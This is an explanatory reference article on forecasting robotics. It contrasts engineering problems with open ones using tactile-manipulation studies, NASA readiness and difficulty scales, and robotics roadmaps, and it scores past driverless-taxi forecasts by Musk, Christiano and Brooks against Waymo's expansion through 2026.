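# Forecasting robotics: engineering problems with known solutions and problems still open

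## What separates an engineering problem from an open problem?

Robotics forecasters try to estimate when robots will be able to do particular kinds of work, and when people will use them for it. They have tried this with driverless cars and are now trying it with general-purpose robots, which are meant to do many different physical tasks in places that nobody has prepared for them, and which may or may not be humanoid. Forecasts for these robots range from a couple of years to several decades away. A good part of that spread comes from forecasters' different judgments about what kind of obstacle stands in the way.

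An engineering problem is an obstacle for which a working method exists, so the remaining work is on cost, reliability, integration or scale. An open problem is one for which nobody has shown a method that reaches the required performance, so nobody knows which work would solve it. Forecasters can roughly estimate when an engineering problem will be solved from the work left and the usual pace of such work. This isn't enough for an open problem, because someone must first find a method, and forecasters can't tell from a work plan how long that will take.

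### How a present-day robot works and learns

A robot arm is a chain of joints moved by motors. Sensors in the joints measure their angles, cameras supply images, and some arms have a force sensor at the wrist. A computer reads these signals many times a second, works out the next small movement and sends it to the motors. The arm seldom ends in anything like a human hand. Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025), describes the two common substitutes, which are suction cups and a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design engineers developed in the mid-1960s. In robotics, manipulation means grasping, moving and changing objects. Dexterity is skilled manipulation with fingers or tools, including control by touch.

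Factory robots have mostly repeated motions that an engineer specified. Many newer robots learn from examples instead, often collected through teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on the usual procedure. An operator either moves one copy of the robot by hand while a second copy follows, or controls the robot with a headset and handheld controllers. The operator repeats a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times, and engineers then train a neural network to mimic the recordings. This has worked for handling towels, which crumple in too many ways for anyone to write rules for them. But the robot can do no better than the operator did, and the operator feels almost nothing of what the robot touches. Companies also use teleoperation to run robots directly, so anyone who watches a demonstration has to find out whether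 a person was controlling the robot.

Robots can also practice in simulation. One program computes the physics of a virtual robot as it tries a task repeatedly, and a learning program strengthens whatever earns a high score. Engineers sometimes use this trial-and-error method, called reinforcement learning, on real robots too. Virtual practice is inexpensive, but contact between surfaces is hard to simulate accurately, and a skill learned in simulation may work less well on a real robot.

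A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction ("put the cup in the sink") into robot movements. Its builders hope it will generalize, which means succeeding on objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. A robot that could not generalize would need new recordings for every new kitchen.

### Tests a forecaster can apply

*Has any system reached the required performance once?* A single success proves, better than any argument could, that the performance is physically possible with today's parts. It proves little else, because a company can film a hundred attempts and publish only the one that worked.

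*Does anyone understand why the remaining failures happen?* A team that knows the causes can work through them one by one, but it may still lack a solution even when the cause is obvious. For example, industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, but Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, points out that a balancing robot may fall on someone when it loses power. His former company, Rethink Robotics, solved a related problem for robot arms with a circuit that turned the unpowered motors into brakes, but he thinks engineers still have to invent the equivalent for two-legged robots.

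*Does more effort give measurable gains?* Brooks reports that over eight years, suction grippers became much better at picking from jumbled piles, both in laboratories and in deployed systems, while hands with jointed fingers improved very slowly. A forecaster can extrapolate from the progress on suction grippers, but there is little trend to extrapolate for jointed fingers.

*Do competing teams follow the same method?* When rivals settle on one method, it often works. The parallel gripper is still the dominant robot hand after sixty years, and one German company sells more than 1,000 varieties of it. This is probably the weakest test, because teams can also settle on a method because it is fashionable. Brooks thinks humanoid makers are doing so now by training robots on video of human hands without data on force or touch. A well-funded project may also back rival methods on purpose, so differing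 methods don't prove that a problem is open.

### The smaller problems behind the main one

Forecasters can apply these tests only to obstacles they have noticed. In *Self driving car bets* (2023), the AI researcher Paul Christiano explained why he had lost a series of bets on driverless taxis. The computer scientist Boaz Barak commented on the post that people can often see that current technology is on track to achieve X, which most regard as the main obstacle to some application Y. Then somebody solves X and discovers many "smaller" problems that also need solutions before anyone can use the technology for Y. If X is picking up an unfamiliar cup, the smaller problems might include a wet cup, a cup with coffee in it, a motor that overheats by noon and a dog that gets in the way. Barak added that solving X on a clean academic benchmark is far from solving it "in the wild".

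Another reader asked for a catalogue of such Zs. One commenter offered the steam engine, which, as he recalled, inventors had patented and modified for about a century before anyone used it in boats at scale. Barak suggested the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, which in his words took "something that's known to work in theory" and solved all the Zs. The example is encouraging because the project solved a long list of Zs quickly once a government decided to pay. According to Barak's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023), it cost about $2 billion, almost 1% of US GDP at the time, and employed more than 100,000 people. It took a little under three years from when General Groves was appointed its head in September 1942 to the successful test in July 1945. Whenever the managers faced a choice between approaches, they pursued all of them in parallel.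 This makes sense if money is not a constraint, because with three independent methods that each have even odds, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1/2)³, or seven in eight.

The same history gives less support for the word "smaller". When the government approved the project, nobody had demonstrated a chain reaction or shown that a factory could separate the material in quantity. *The Manhattan Project* (2022), a blogger's essay, reports that in October 1942 the estimate of how much fissionable material a bomb needed was good only to within a factor of ten. When Groves asked a couple of months later whether the leading method of producing plutonium would work, one expert was 99% confident and another gave it a 1% chance. So some of the Zs were open problems at the time, and they look like engineering mainly because they were solved. Barak himself rejects the idea that the bomb was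 all "engineering details", since unexpected obstacles kept requiring new ideas.

The physicists did have a theory, which let them work out on paper roughly how plutonium would behave before anyone had made any. Barak contrasts this with AI, where people can predict near-term benchmark scores fairly well but not much beyond them. Robot learning seems to be in the same position, because no formula gives the number of recordings needed to train a robot hand to button a shirt.

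### A matter of degree

Whether an obstacle has a known solution depends on the exact requirements. A robot that folds 90% of towels correctly is a known solution for a laundry where a worker can fold the rest. If the customer requires 99.99%, the failure rate has to fall a thousandfold, and the method that reached 90% may not be able to prevent the remaining failures. A forecaster therefore can't classify "folding towels" without specifying the success rate, the surroundings and the price.

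Christiano took a similar lesson from his lost bets, writing that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much bigger than an outsider would guess from academic benchmarks. But he also warned against expecting the same trouble everywhere. Driving is easy most of the time, but success depends on handling the rare dangerous moments, whereas a software engineer can test the work and correct it. Physical jobs range from handling towels, where a robot can pick up what it drops, to helping elderly people out of bed, where it can't undo the harm of dropping someone.

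Price also affects where the line falls between an engineering problem and an open one. When the Manhattan Project ran short of copper, the US Treasury lent it 15,000 tons of silver for the plant that separated uranium electromagnetically. Only a government at war would have built a plant on those terms. After the war, many countries built a bomb, or came within reach of one, at much lower cost, and Barak suggests a general principle that the cost of a new advance falls exponentially with time. If he is right, a prohibitive price is mostly a reason to wait. But the principle is loose, and a forecaster who applies it to a particular motor or sensor should look for the actual price history.

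### From a demonstration to wide adoption

People who agree about the obstacles can still misunderstand each other, because "robots will do this by 2035" may refer to any of four events. In a demonstration, a robot does the task at least once under conditions its makers chose. A reliable capability means the robot does the task at a stated success rate in the places where it will work. A profitable product does the task at a total cost, including repairs and human supervision, below what customers will pay. Wide adoption means a large share of potential users have the product. Engineers have formal scales for some of these stages, but even this rough division prevents a lot of confusion.

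Brooks used a similar division in 2018, when he gave dates for a robot that could get around almost any US home, including its steps and clutter. He predicted a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. On 1 January 2026, he judged that no robot suitable for homes had managed a cluttered home with a single step. Summarizing his forecast as "home robots in 2026" would have been nine years too early for an affordable robot, which is what matters to most households.

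Brooks attributes such gaps to people wrongly assuming that new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the wider economy all move at the same speed. His example of very fast deployment is SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose launch total grew by 38% a year for eight years. At that rate, a company with 10,000 robots in homes would have about 130,000 eight years later. Brooks cites the chief executive of a humanoid company who expects robots in 10% of US households by 2030, which is more than ten million homes. Household robots could well spread faster than rockets, so 38% is not an upper limit. Brooks also has a stake in the argument, since his present company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to answer investors who prefer humanoids, but this does not affect the arithmetic.

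### A battery and a key

A household robot might need a battery that lasts through an eight-hour day and the ability to find a key in a pocket by touch.

Battery life in humanoids is a known engineering problem, though perhaps an expensive one. Brooks puts the battery life of current humanoids in minutes rather than hours, while other estimates run to a few hours. Both fall short of a working day, but the shortfall is easy to analyse because running time is the energy in the battery divided by the power the robot draws. For example, a robot that draws 500 watts from a one-kilowatt-hour pack runs for two hours, so an eight-hour day takes four packs. Carrying all four adds weight, which raises the draw. The robot could also swap packs, charge between jobs or run on a cable. Robots on wall power can already run for much longer. One of Rethink's stationary Sawyer robots had logged 35,236 hours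 when it shut down in late 2025, the equivalent of four years without a break. Engineers can measure every watt they save, and the makers all start from much the same lithium-ion cells.

The key is harder to classify. *TACTFUL*, an Amazon study by Kamtikar, Kim and colleagues (2026), opens with nearly this case, describing how a person effortlessly tells keys from a water bottle in a cluttered bag. The study's robot had a five-fingered hand with 1,062 touch-sensing points and no camera. It learned from 5,311 teleoperated demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning on the real machine, because simulators do not yet reproduce touch faithfully enough. Three 3D-printed objects lay in a bin of known size, and the robot had to locate and identify the one the team named. It succeeded in 77% of trials, with twelve trials for each object. It did not have to take anything out, the objects stayed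 still, and it had models of all three shapes in advance. The robot relied heavily on those models, and its success rate fell to 34% when the team removed the program that completes a whole shape from scattered touches.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GLoTouch*, had their robot retrieve the object without learned control. A two-fingered gripper holds a probe and sweeps the container until the wrist sensor registers contact. The robot then puts the probe down, squeezes each object between touch-sensing fingertips and compares the result with a 3D model of the target. It retrieved the right one of five objects in 38 of 50 physical trials, after succeeding in 84 of 100 simulated trials. *Locating and Grasping Objects by a Robot Arm Covered with Sensitive Skin* (2025) describes another method, in which the arm explores with its entire surface before the gripper closes in, and reports a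 success rate of 85.7% with one object.

The three teams used different methods, and none of them tried a pocket. More work does improve results within a single experiment. Li and colleagues raised recognition from 68% to 90% by adding further cues to the comparison of shapes. They also identified their failures, mainly a toy train that the robot mistook for a toy truck and objects that toppled in the grip. In a pocket, however, cloth closes around the hand and the key slides away when a finger touches it. Kamtikar and colleagues left moving objects out of their experiments because it is hard to tell without vision where a displaced object has gone. Finding a known, rigid object in a bin seems to be becoming an engineering problem, but finding a key in a pocket is still an open one. A forecaster who used the bin results to predict a date for the pocket would be assuming that one of these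 methods carries over.

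## How do engineers grade the distance to a solution?

NASA has to plan spacecraft around parts that nobody has flown yet, so it needs a way to compare unfinished technologies. According to the National Academies' *NASA Technology Readiness Levels*, the agency introduced a scale of seven readiness levels in the 1980s and expanded it to nine in a 1995 white paper. That paper, *Technology Readiness Levels* by NASA's John Mankins, defines each level and gives examples.

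| Readiness level | What engineers must have | Example from Mankins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observations of basic principles | Strength of a new fibre at different temperatures |
| 2 | An idea for a use, still speculative | Possible devices made from a new superconductor |
| 3 | Analysis and laboratory experiments that confirm the critical function | Hydrogen brought to the state a new propellant requires |
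| 4 | Parts that work together in a laboratory | A control algorithm run with bench-top gyroscopes and simulated inputs |
| 5 | Parts that work with realistic supporting equipment in a relevant environment | A new solar material, built into an array and tested in a vacuum chamber under artificial sunlight |
| 6 | A representative prototype that works in a relevant environment | A scaled-down radiator flown on the Space Shuttle |
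| 7 | A prototype at or near full scale that works in space | The Mars Pathfinder rover |
| 8 | The finished system, after it has passed its qualification tests | The first unit of a new launch vehicle |
| 9 | The finished system, after successful missions | Small fixes in the first month or so after launch |

A technology moves up the scale when engineers test more of the real system in more realistic conditions. A "relevant environment" has to include whatever might make the technology fail. Mankins's radiator had to be tested in space because whether it works depends on the combined effects of weightlessness, vacuum and temperature. For a household robot, the relevant environment would presumably be an occupied home that the engineers have not tidied first.

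The steps between levels differ greatly in cost, so a robot at level 5 is not five-ninths of the way to a product. Mankins expected level 4 to cost several times as much as level 3, and level 5 several times as much as level 4, with level 8 typically the most expensive. He also ruled that an upgrade must be graded again on its own evidence. A company that puts a new hand on a proven warehouse robot can't claim the robot's level 9 for the hand.

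### How hard is the rest of the way?

Readiness levels describe what engineers have already shown. In a second white paper, *Research & Development Degree of Difficulty (R&D3)* (1998), Mankins proposed a companion scale for the work still ahead. It grades how likely a normal research effort is to meet its goals, including those for reliability and cost.

| Degree of difficulty | Chance of success | Rocket-engine example | Approaches to pursue |
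|---|---|---|---|
| I | 99% | Twice the thrust of an existing engine | One |
| II | 90% | An engine that can fire a few times, where the existing one is expendable | One, begun early enough to leave time for an alternative |
| III | 80% | An engine that can fire tens of times, possibly on another propellant | At least two |
| IV | 50% | An air-breathing engine that can fire hundreds of times | Several, with time left to change the whole system concept |
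| V | 10–20% | None; the goal needs a fundamental breakthrough | Basic research before anyone settles on a design |

Mankins gave no data behind these probabilities, so they are expert opinion. His advice on how many approaches to try fits them fairly well. If each of *n* independent approaches has a chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as with the Manhattan Project's parallel methods. A manager who wants a 95% chance of success needs one approach at degree I, two at degrees II and III, and five at degree IV. Degree V requires fourteen, even at the upper figure of 20%. The approaches are also least likely to be independent at degree V, because teams that all lack the same piece of knowledge will probably fail together.

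A project can rate very differently on the two scales. Suppose a company has a swappable battery pack and a touch-guided robot hand, both working on a laboratory bench and so at readiness level 4. Getting the battery into a humanoid might be degree I or II of difficulty, while getting the hand to find a key in a pocket could be degree IV or V. A forecaster who saw only the readiness levels would have no reason to give them different dates. The forecaster could also overestimate the difficulty of a technology that is at a low level only because nobody has paid for the next test. NASA slides on project risk list the degree of difficulty next to the "gap" between a technology's current and required readiness levels.

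Degrees I and II correspond roughly to engineering problems with known solutions, and degree V is an open problem. Degrees III and IV are harder to place, because a method exists for something similar and nobody is sure how far it can be extended. Many disagreements about robots concern problems in these two degrees.

### Readiness depends on generality

Robot vacuum cleaners are ordinary products, but a robot that does all the cleaning is not, so "home cleaning robots" can't have a single readiness level. *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020), a technical report for the European Commission, therefore divides each technology into levels of generality and grades each level separately. Its evidence came from published research and existing products, and a panel of sixteen specialists reviewed the results. The second edition (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues,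 2022) updated the grades and added warehouse robots.

For cars, engineers use the industry's levels of automation. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At level 3, the driver has to take over when the car requests it. A level 4 car needs no driver within set conditions, such as particular streets and weather. A level 5 car could drive wherever a skilled person can.

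| Technology and generality | Readiness in 2020 | Readiness in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, level 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Driving, level 3 | 8 in the text, 5–7 in the chart's caption | 5–9 |
| Driving, level 4 | 5–7 | 4–7, most often 5 |
| Driving, level 5 | 1–3 | Up to 4 |
| Cleaning, one task without handling varied objects (vacuuming) | 9 | 9 |
| Cleaning, one task with varied objects (folding laundry) | 3 | 3 |
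| Cleaning, many chores with one robot | 1 | 1 |
| Warehouses, carrying goods in an adapted building | No grade | 9 |
| Warehouses, carrying goods in an ordinary building, possibly among people | No grade | 7–9 |
| Warehouses, picking and handling goods | No grade | 5–8 |

These grades are now out of date, and some were debatable at the time. Waymo had been running driverless taxis in the suburbs of Phoenix since late 2020. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues called this one of the greatest achievements in autonomous driving so far, yet they usually gave level 4 driving a grade of 5, because they were averaging over everything that counts as level 4, including trucks on highways and cars that park themselves. The Phoenix service alone would have earned at least a 7, since it was carrying passengers in the place where it was meant to work. They also considered level 5 somewhat ill-defined, because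 it differs from level 4 only in the range of conditions the car can handle.

The pattern across a row of grades may be more useful than any single grade. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggested that a technology looks more promising if its readiness falls gradually as the task broadens than if it drops suddenly. The grade for home cleaning drops from 9 to 3 when the robot must handle varied objects. Warehouse robots also have to handle objects, but their grade falls only to 5–8, probably partly because a warehouse can choose its containers and lighting and can use suction cups for many of its goods. Manipulation, like home cleaning, is therefore too broad a category for a single grade.

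### A taxi and a tidy house

The grades that follow are this reference's own illustration and not a published assessment.

Some driverless taxis serve a mapped part of one city, stop in weather their operator considers unsafe, and can ask remote staff for advice. Their readiness level is 9 where they have carried paying passengers for years, and 7 or 8 in a city where the same company is still testing them. Adding another city with similar roads and weather has a difficulty of about degree II, because the company is moderately extending a method that works, but unfamiliar junctions or local rules could still require changes. Heavy snow might raise the difficulty to III, and so might a requirement to make a profit, because Mankins counted cost among the goals.

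A robot that tidies any home has to move around, recognize what it finds, pick things up and know where they belong. Some parts of the system are mature, since wheeled robots cross flat floors every day. But "any home" includes homes with steps and clutter, which Brooks judged home robots could not yet handle. Level 3 or perhaps 4 seems fair for the whole system. A robot that only puts toys in a box, in one flat without stairs, might reach 5 or 6.

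I'd rate the difficulty of the any-home robot at about degree IV, though people will disagree most about this rating. Someone who expects present learning methods to work with more data might choose III, and someone who thinks touch requires a new idea might choose V. Even if they watched the same demonstrations and agreed on the readiness level, the first could put the chance of success at 80% and the second at 20%.

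### Objections to the grades

The most common complaint is that the grades are subjective. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, describe expert grading as slow, costly and inconsistent between raters. The 2020 *AI Watch* report even gives level 3 driving two conflicting grades. Ten of that report's sixteen reviewers worked at the same university as one of its authors, which makes them a less independent check.

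People who use the scales mostly accept that grading requires judgment. MITRE's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a guide from an American research organization, recommends the scales as a shorthand that experts must supplement. Vasquez and colleagues try to use software to make the judgment more consistent. One language model looks for evidence of testing, and six others look for gaps in areas such as data quality and legal permission. The lowest verdict sets the grade, and a final model may lower it but not raise it. They tested this system on graduate theses, so it is unclear how well it would grade a robot company. They also describe an earlier language-model assistant that matched experts' grades on four of eight prototypes and came within one level on another three. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and one level can be the difference between working in a laboratory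 and working in the real world.

A related objection is that a high readiness level can hide risks specific to AI. Vasquez and colleagues cite interviews in which defence experts called the classical scale ineffective for AI. The interviewers built a replacement that also considers data, governance and the readiness of human users, and some commercial systems at level 9 on the classical scale dropped to level 1 on the new one. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) keeps readiness but adds trust as a second dimension for autonomous systems in space. A separate grade for trust seems sensible for robots that work near people, because a machine can be mature in one warehouse and still behave unpredictably somewhere new.

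A whole system can also be less ready than its parts. Engineers usually deal with this by using a minimum rule, which rates a system as only as ready as its least ready essential part. Vasquez and colleagues adopt this rule from earlier work on machine learning. They also grade each project at the level of generality its makers claim, so a robot that works in one kitchen gets a low grade if its makers claim it works in every kitchen. The minimum rule can still overrate a system, because mature parts may fail in combination. If a robot succeeds at 99% of its pick-ups and its errors are independent, it would finish a room that needs fifty pick-ups without an error only about 60% of the time. Mankins's scale partly allows for this by requiring tests of the assembled parts from level 4 onward.

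Neither scale gives dates. A forecaster who knows only that a technology has a 50% chance of success can't tell whether to expect it in three years or thirty. NASA treated this as a separate problem and spent a year developing a process for estimating the cost and schedule of technologies between levels 2 and 6. Forecasters could also take a starting rate from funding records. ERA-LEARN's *EC Report on Technology Readiness Levels (TRL) to analyse Technology Progression* reports that most projects in Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, begin at levels 1–3 and almost half reach levels 6–8 by the end. But funders chose these projects, so work on harder or less fashionable problems may do worse.

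*Making Sense of the Robotized Pandemic Response* (2020), a study of robots used against COVID-19, points out that readiness levels leave out market factors such as whether customers are ready. A robot can therefore reach level 9 even if almost no one adopts it.

### Checking the experts' roadmaps

Groups of robotics researchers have also sorted obstacles in roadmaps that people can check years later. About 120 people from industry and universities produced the first US robotics roadmap and presented it to government in 2009. Later groups revised it.

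More than 150 scientists contributed to the 2016 edition. Henrik Christensen of UC San Diego, one of its leaders, said at the time that self-driving cars were progressing faster than expected, while dexterous grippers, intuitive user interfaces and hardware-software integration were progressing more slowly (Xconomy, *New U.S. “Roadmap” Lays Out Routes to Accelerate Robotic Technologies*, 2016).

Christensen, Amato and colleagues (2021) shared his worry about grippers. In the 2020 edition of *A Roadmap for US Robotics*, they still called the lack of flexible grippers a major limitation and asked for research to get closer to "the dexterity of a young child". But they saw major progress in picking goods for online shops, which fits the warehouse grades of 2022. Shop-cleaning robots could navigate, but getting them to work for long periods with little human help remained a major challenge. For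 homes, they expected a wave of companion robots soon, with a limited set of tasks. They thought supporting elderly people who live alone would take "a leap in performance".

Christensen and colleagues had also just seen a market appear that hardly anyone had planned for. More than 100 companies were pursuing robots that disinfect rooms with ultraviolet light, a business they said had been unrealistic a few months earlier. The pandemic had changed demand far more than technology, and a list of technical obstacles is little help in predicting such a change.

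In 2018, the journal *Science Robotics* published a list of ten grand challenges, including new materials, power sources, robot swarms, medical robots and ethics. Most of these are fields of research, and it is hard to say when a field has succeeded, so the list is less useful for scoring forecasts than a roadmap with dates.

The 2016 roadmap predicted that within ten years autonomous vehicles could drive in any city and on unpaved roads as safely as the average human-driven car. In 2026, driverless taxis carry passengers in selected cities, which is impressive but much less than the roadmap predicted. The experts were right that driving was advancing faster than dexterous hands, but they overestimated its progress. Christensen and colleagues sounded more cautious four years later, noting that human drivers cover about 100 million miles between fatal accidents and that matching this was "far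 from trivial". Christensen's other 2016 prediction, that children born that year would never have to learn to drive, can't be scored until the 2030s.

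## How did forecasts of driverless cars turn out?

Between 2015 and 2020, technology executives repeatedly predicted that cars would soon drive themselves, and many gave a year. Elon Musk of Tesla gave several. In May 2019 the journalist Victor Luckerson listed some of these forecasts in *The Ringer*, and Brooks repeated the list in *AGI Has Been Delayed*. The list also included a hope expressed by Chris Urmson, who had led the Google project that became Waymo and by 2019 ran a rival company, Aurora. The last forecast in the table comes from an interview that one of Brooks's readers quoted in the comments.

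| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2015: Teslas will have "complete autonomy" | 2017, with regulators' approval a year later | Drivers still had to pay attention in 2019 |
| Musk, 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | It had not happened by May 2019 |
| Musk, 2017: people will be able to sleep safely in their Teslas | About 2019 | Sleeping at the wheel was still extremely dangerous |
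| Musk, 2019: a million Teslas will need no attention from anyone | 2020 | Tesla started a taxi service in 2025, with an employee in each car |
| Urmson: driverless cars will be so plentiful that his son won't need a licence | 2020 | Waymo had just opened a driverless service in the Phoenix suburbs |
| Urmson, 2019: tens of thousands of driverless vehicles on the road | 2024 | Waymo, the US leader, had about 1,500 cars in May 2025 |

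When Musk made his 2019 promise, Brooks publicly predicted that there would be no truly autonomous Tesla taxis at the end of 2020. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies, said he would eat the cars if there were a million. Brooks was right, and by September 2026 Musk's million taxis were years overdue. According to dpa-AFX's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026), Tesla was by then offering driverless rides in several cities, including Austin and Dallas, but Brooks had written the month before that a person still sat in every Tesla taxi or followed in a chase car.

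Brooks also keeps a chart of twenty predictions that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by 2025, and Brooks found in January 2026 that none of those had come true. He is strict about what counts as driverless, so someone else might count one or two as correct.

### Christiano's bets

Paul Christiano's forecast is easier to score because he gave a probability and staked money on it. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in 10 US cities by July 2023. He then made about a dozen similar bets, because everyone he talked to disagreed. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016, 50–60% in mid-2017, and less than 50% by 2018. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field. His main reason for the forecast was that seven years is a long time, and he thought people were too confident in extrapolating from what the technology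 couldn't do yet.

He lost, because in July 2023 only Waymo's service in Phoenix clearly met the terms. One reader pointed out that Cruise, owned by General Motors, was also giving driverless rides in San Francisco and Austin and had announced more cities. Others replied that San Francisco had a waiting list, and that many customers there could ride only between 10 pm and 5 am, in half the city. General Motors suspended Cruise later that year and disbanded it in December 2024, so even a count that included Cruise's cities would soon have fallen.

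Christiano later thought he should have said 30–40% on the same evidence. At 60% he expected to win 20 cents for each dollar he staked, but at 35% he would have expected to lose 30 cents. He also thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. The outcome alone can't show this. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Since driverless cars didn't reach ten cities in time, 60% scores 0.36, 35% scores about 0.12 and 10% scores 0.01. The dozen bets hardly add to the evidence, because most of them won or lost together.

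Christiano argues that 10% was too low because the event came close to happening. By 2023 the technology and regulations were mature enough for companies to open services, so the date of the tenth city depended on chance events such as the pandemic, which had set back ride-hailing. Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas about two and a half years after his deadline, which gives him some support. An event that misses a seven-year deadline by that much probably had a better than 10% chance of meeting it, as judged in 2016.

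He also denied that most experts had been wildly optimistic. Nearly everyone he consulted thought 50% was too high, and the three people who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. He attributed the reputation for optimism to vague headlines, "Elon Musk saying things", and company valuations, which even a modest chance of success could justify.

This is only partly convincing. The people Christiano argued with were not a representative sample, and Urmson, who knew the technology as well as anyone, had hoped for 2020. The 2016 US robotics roadmap was also too optimistic. But specialists can have doubts while executives make promises, and someone who reads only the promises will overestimate how confident the field was.

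Christiano learned from his loss about the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough", and also that the experts' consensus had contained information about barriers that are hard to put into words. Afterwards he gave slightly more weight to skeptical priors. He kept the change small because an event at even odds fails half the time and his other AI predictions had missed in both directions about equally often. He also questioned whether driving is an easy task that machines should have mastered early. Evolution made people excellent at perceiving and reacting quickly, so driving could be as hard to automate as engineering or science.

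### Fifteen cities

In July 2023 Christiano made a new forecast in reply to a reader. His median estimate for when a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in 10 of the 50 largest US cities was two and a half years away, or January 2026. He had first written two years and changed it within a minute, which he mentioned to show that the estimate was not very stable. He was also willing to repeat the old bet at even odds with a deadline of July 2028.

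Waymo has opened service in far more cities than any other company. EVMagz lists the early cities in order, and Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) announced four more at once. Panzer's *Waymo Starts Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service in Nashville* (2026) and CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) give the dates of the next openings.

| First public riders | Cities | Waymo's total |
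|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Phoenix (suburbs at first) | 1 |
| 2024 | San Francisco (limited rides from 2022), Los Angeles | 3 |
| 2025 | Austin, Atlanta | 5 |
| January 2026 | Miami | 6 |
| 24 February 2026 | Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando | 10 |
| 7 April 2026 | Nashville | 11 |
| 1 September 2026 | Denver, San Diego, Tampa | 14 |
| By 3 November 2026 | Las Vegas | 15 |

The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026) reports the total of 15. It was still 15 in December, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Waymo's list already includes every city that dpa-AFX named for Tesla and the two where Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, has a small service.

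Orlando is not among the 50 largest US cities, so it doesn't count under Christiano's terms. Waymo's tenth qualifying city was Nashville, three months after his median. If Zoox's service in Las Vegas counts, the tenth city came in February. KTNV's *Waymo expands robotaxi services to Las Vegas* dates Zoox's service there to September 2025.

But Christiano had written "a member of the public", and at first Waymo admitted riders in most of the new cities by invitation only. Waymo's series of short posts, *From the road* (2026), announced that anyone could hail a car in Nashville from 25 June. The 4 August post announced the same for Dallas, the 20 August post for Houston, and the 14 October post for San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. By this stricter count, the tenth large city opened no later than mid-October, about nine months after the median. Both results are good for a forecast he revised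 while typing, and he would have won the repeat bet.

Christiano separately gave a median of three and a half years, or January 2027, for services that cover more than half of a city's commutes. He calculated coverage by multiplying the share of days on which the cars can run by the share of commute endpoints inside the service area. Ten cities seem unlikely to reach that level by January. When Waymo opened in Houston, it served about 25 of the city's more than 600 square miles, according to KERA News' *Waymo expands ride-hailing services to Dallas, Houston* (2026). In Nashville, it began with 60 square miles (Waymo, 2026). These figures somewhat understate coverage, because Waymo has since enlarged several of its service areas and city centres contain more than their share of workplaces. Still, a service can be available in ten cities long before most residents could use it to get to work.

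### Brooks's dates

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a table of predictions and promised to score it every year until 2050. For most events he gave a year before which the event would not happen, without a probability. A prediction of "no earlier than 2028" is right if the event has not happened by the end of 2027, even if it never happens. For a few events he also gave a year by which they would happen, and he marked others "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. He scored several of the predictions early in an August 2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

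| Event | Brooks's date | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway lane where driverless cars communicate and travel fast and close together | No earlier than 2024 | Right; he found no plans for one anywhere |
| First driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | No earlier than 2021 | Disputed |
| Such services in 10 major cities, with cars that people also drive themselves | No earlier than 2025 | Right; Waymo's cars have no such second use |
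| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | No earlier than 2028 | Brooks scored it as right in August |
| Taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off, even in a limited area | No earlier than 2032 | Disputed |
| A city bans parking and human-driven cars from a sizeable area | No earlier than 2027, by 2031 | Early date right; late date "in grave danger" |
| Driverless taxis on all streets of Greenwich Village in New York and Cambridgeport in Massachusetts | No earlier than 2035 | Not yet due |

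A "no earlier than" date is wrong only if the event happens before it, so a forecaster could keep a perfect record by adding a few decades to every date. Brooks acknowledges this. He now considers his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic, yet he expects to mark them "not wrong" in the 2030s. His dates were useful in 2018 because they contradicted promises that many people believed. But they don't show when he expected each event to happen, so nobody can compare them directly with Christiano's medians.

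In August, Brooks supported his prediction about 50 cities by reasoning that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then quintuple in 2027. Waymo was already taking invited riders in eleven cities when he wrote this, and by November it had reached fifteen. To prove him wrong, it would have to open at least 35 more by the end of 2027, after opening ten in 2026. Waymo says only that it is preparing for "20+ cities". The prediction still looks safe, though by a smaller margin than Brooks expected.

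### What counts as driverless?

Brooks and his critics dispute two predictions in the table because they define a driverless taxi differently. In January 2025 Brooks acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like the one he had predicted for no earlier than 2032. But he has not marked the prediction as wrong, mainly because people assist the cars. When a car can't handle a situation, remote staff can tell it what to do, for instance to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. After two dozen rides in 2025, he also complains that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his house.

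Brooks argues that the companies promised cars that would need no further human control, but have since used the same name for cars that still need help from remote workers. He adds that driverless taxis were supposed to be cheap because nobody would have to pay a driver, and every remote worker reduces that saving. The companies don't publish how often their cars need help, although Brooks reports a belief that it is every few miles.

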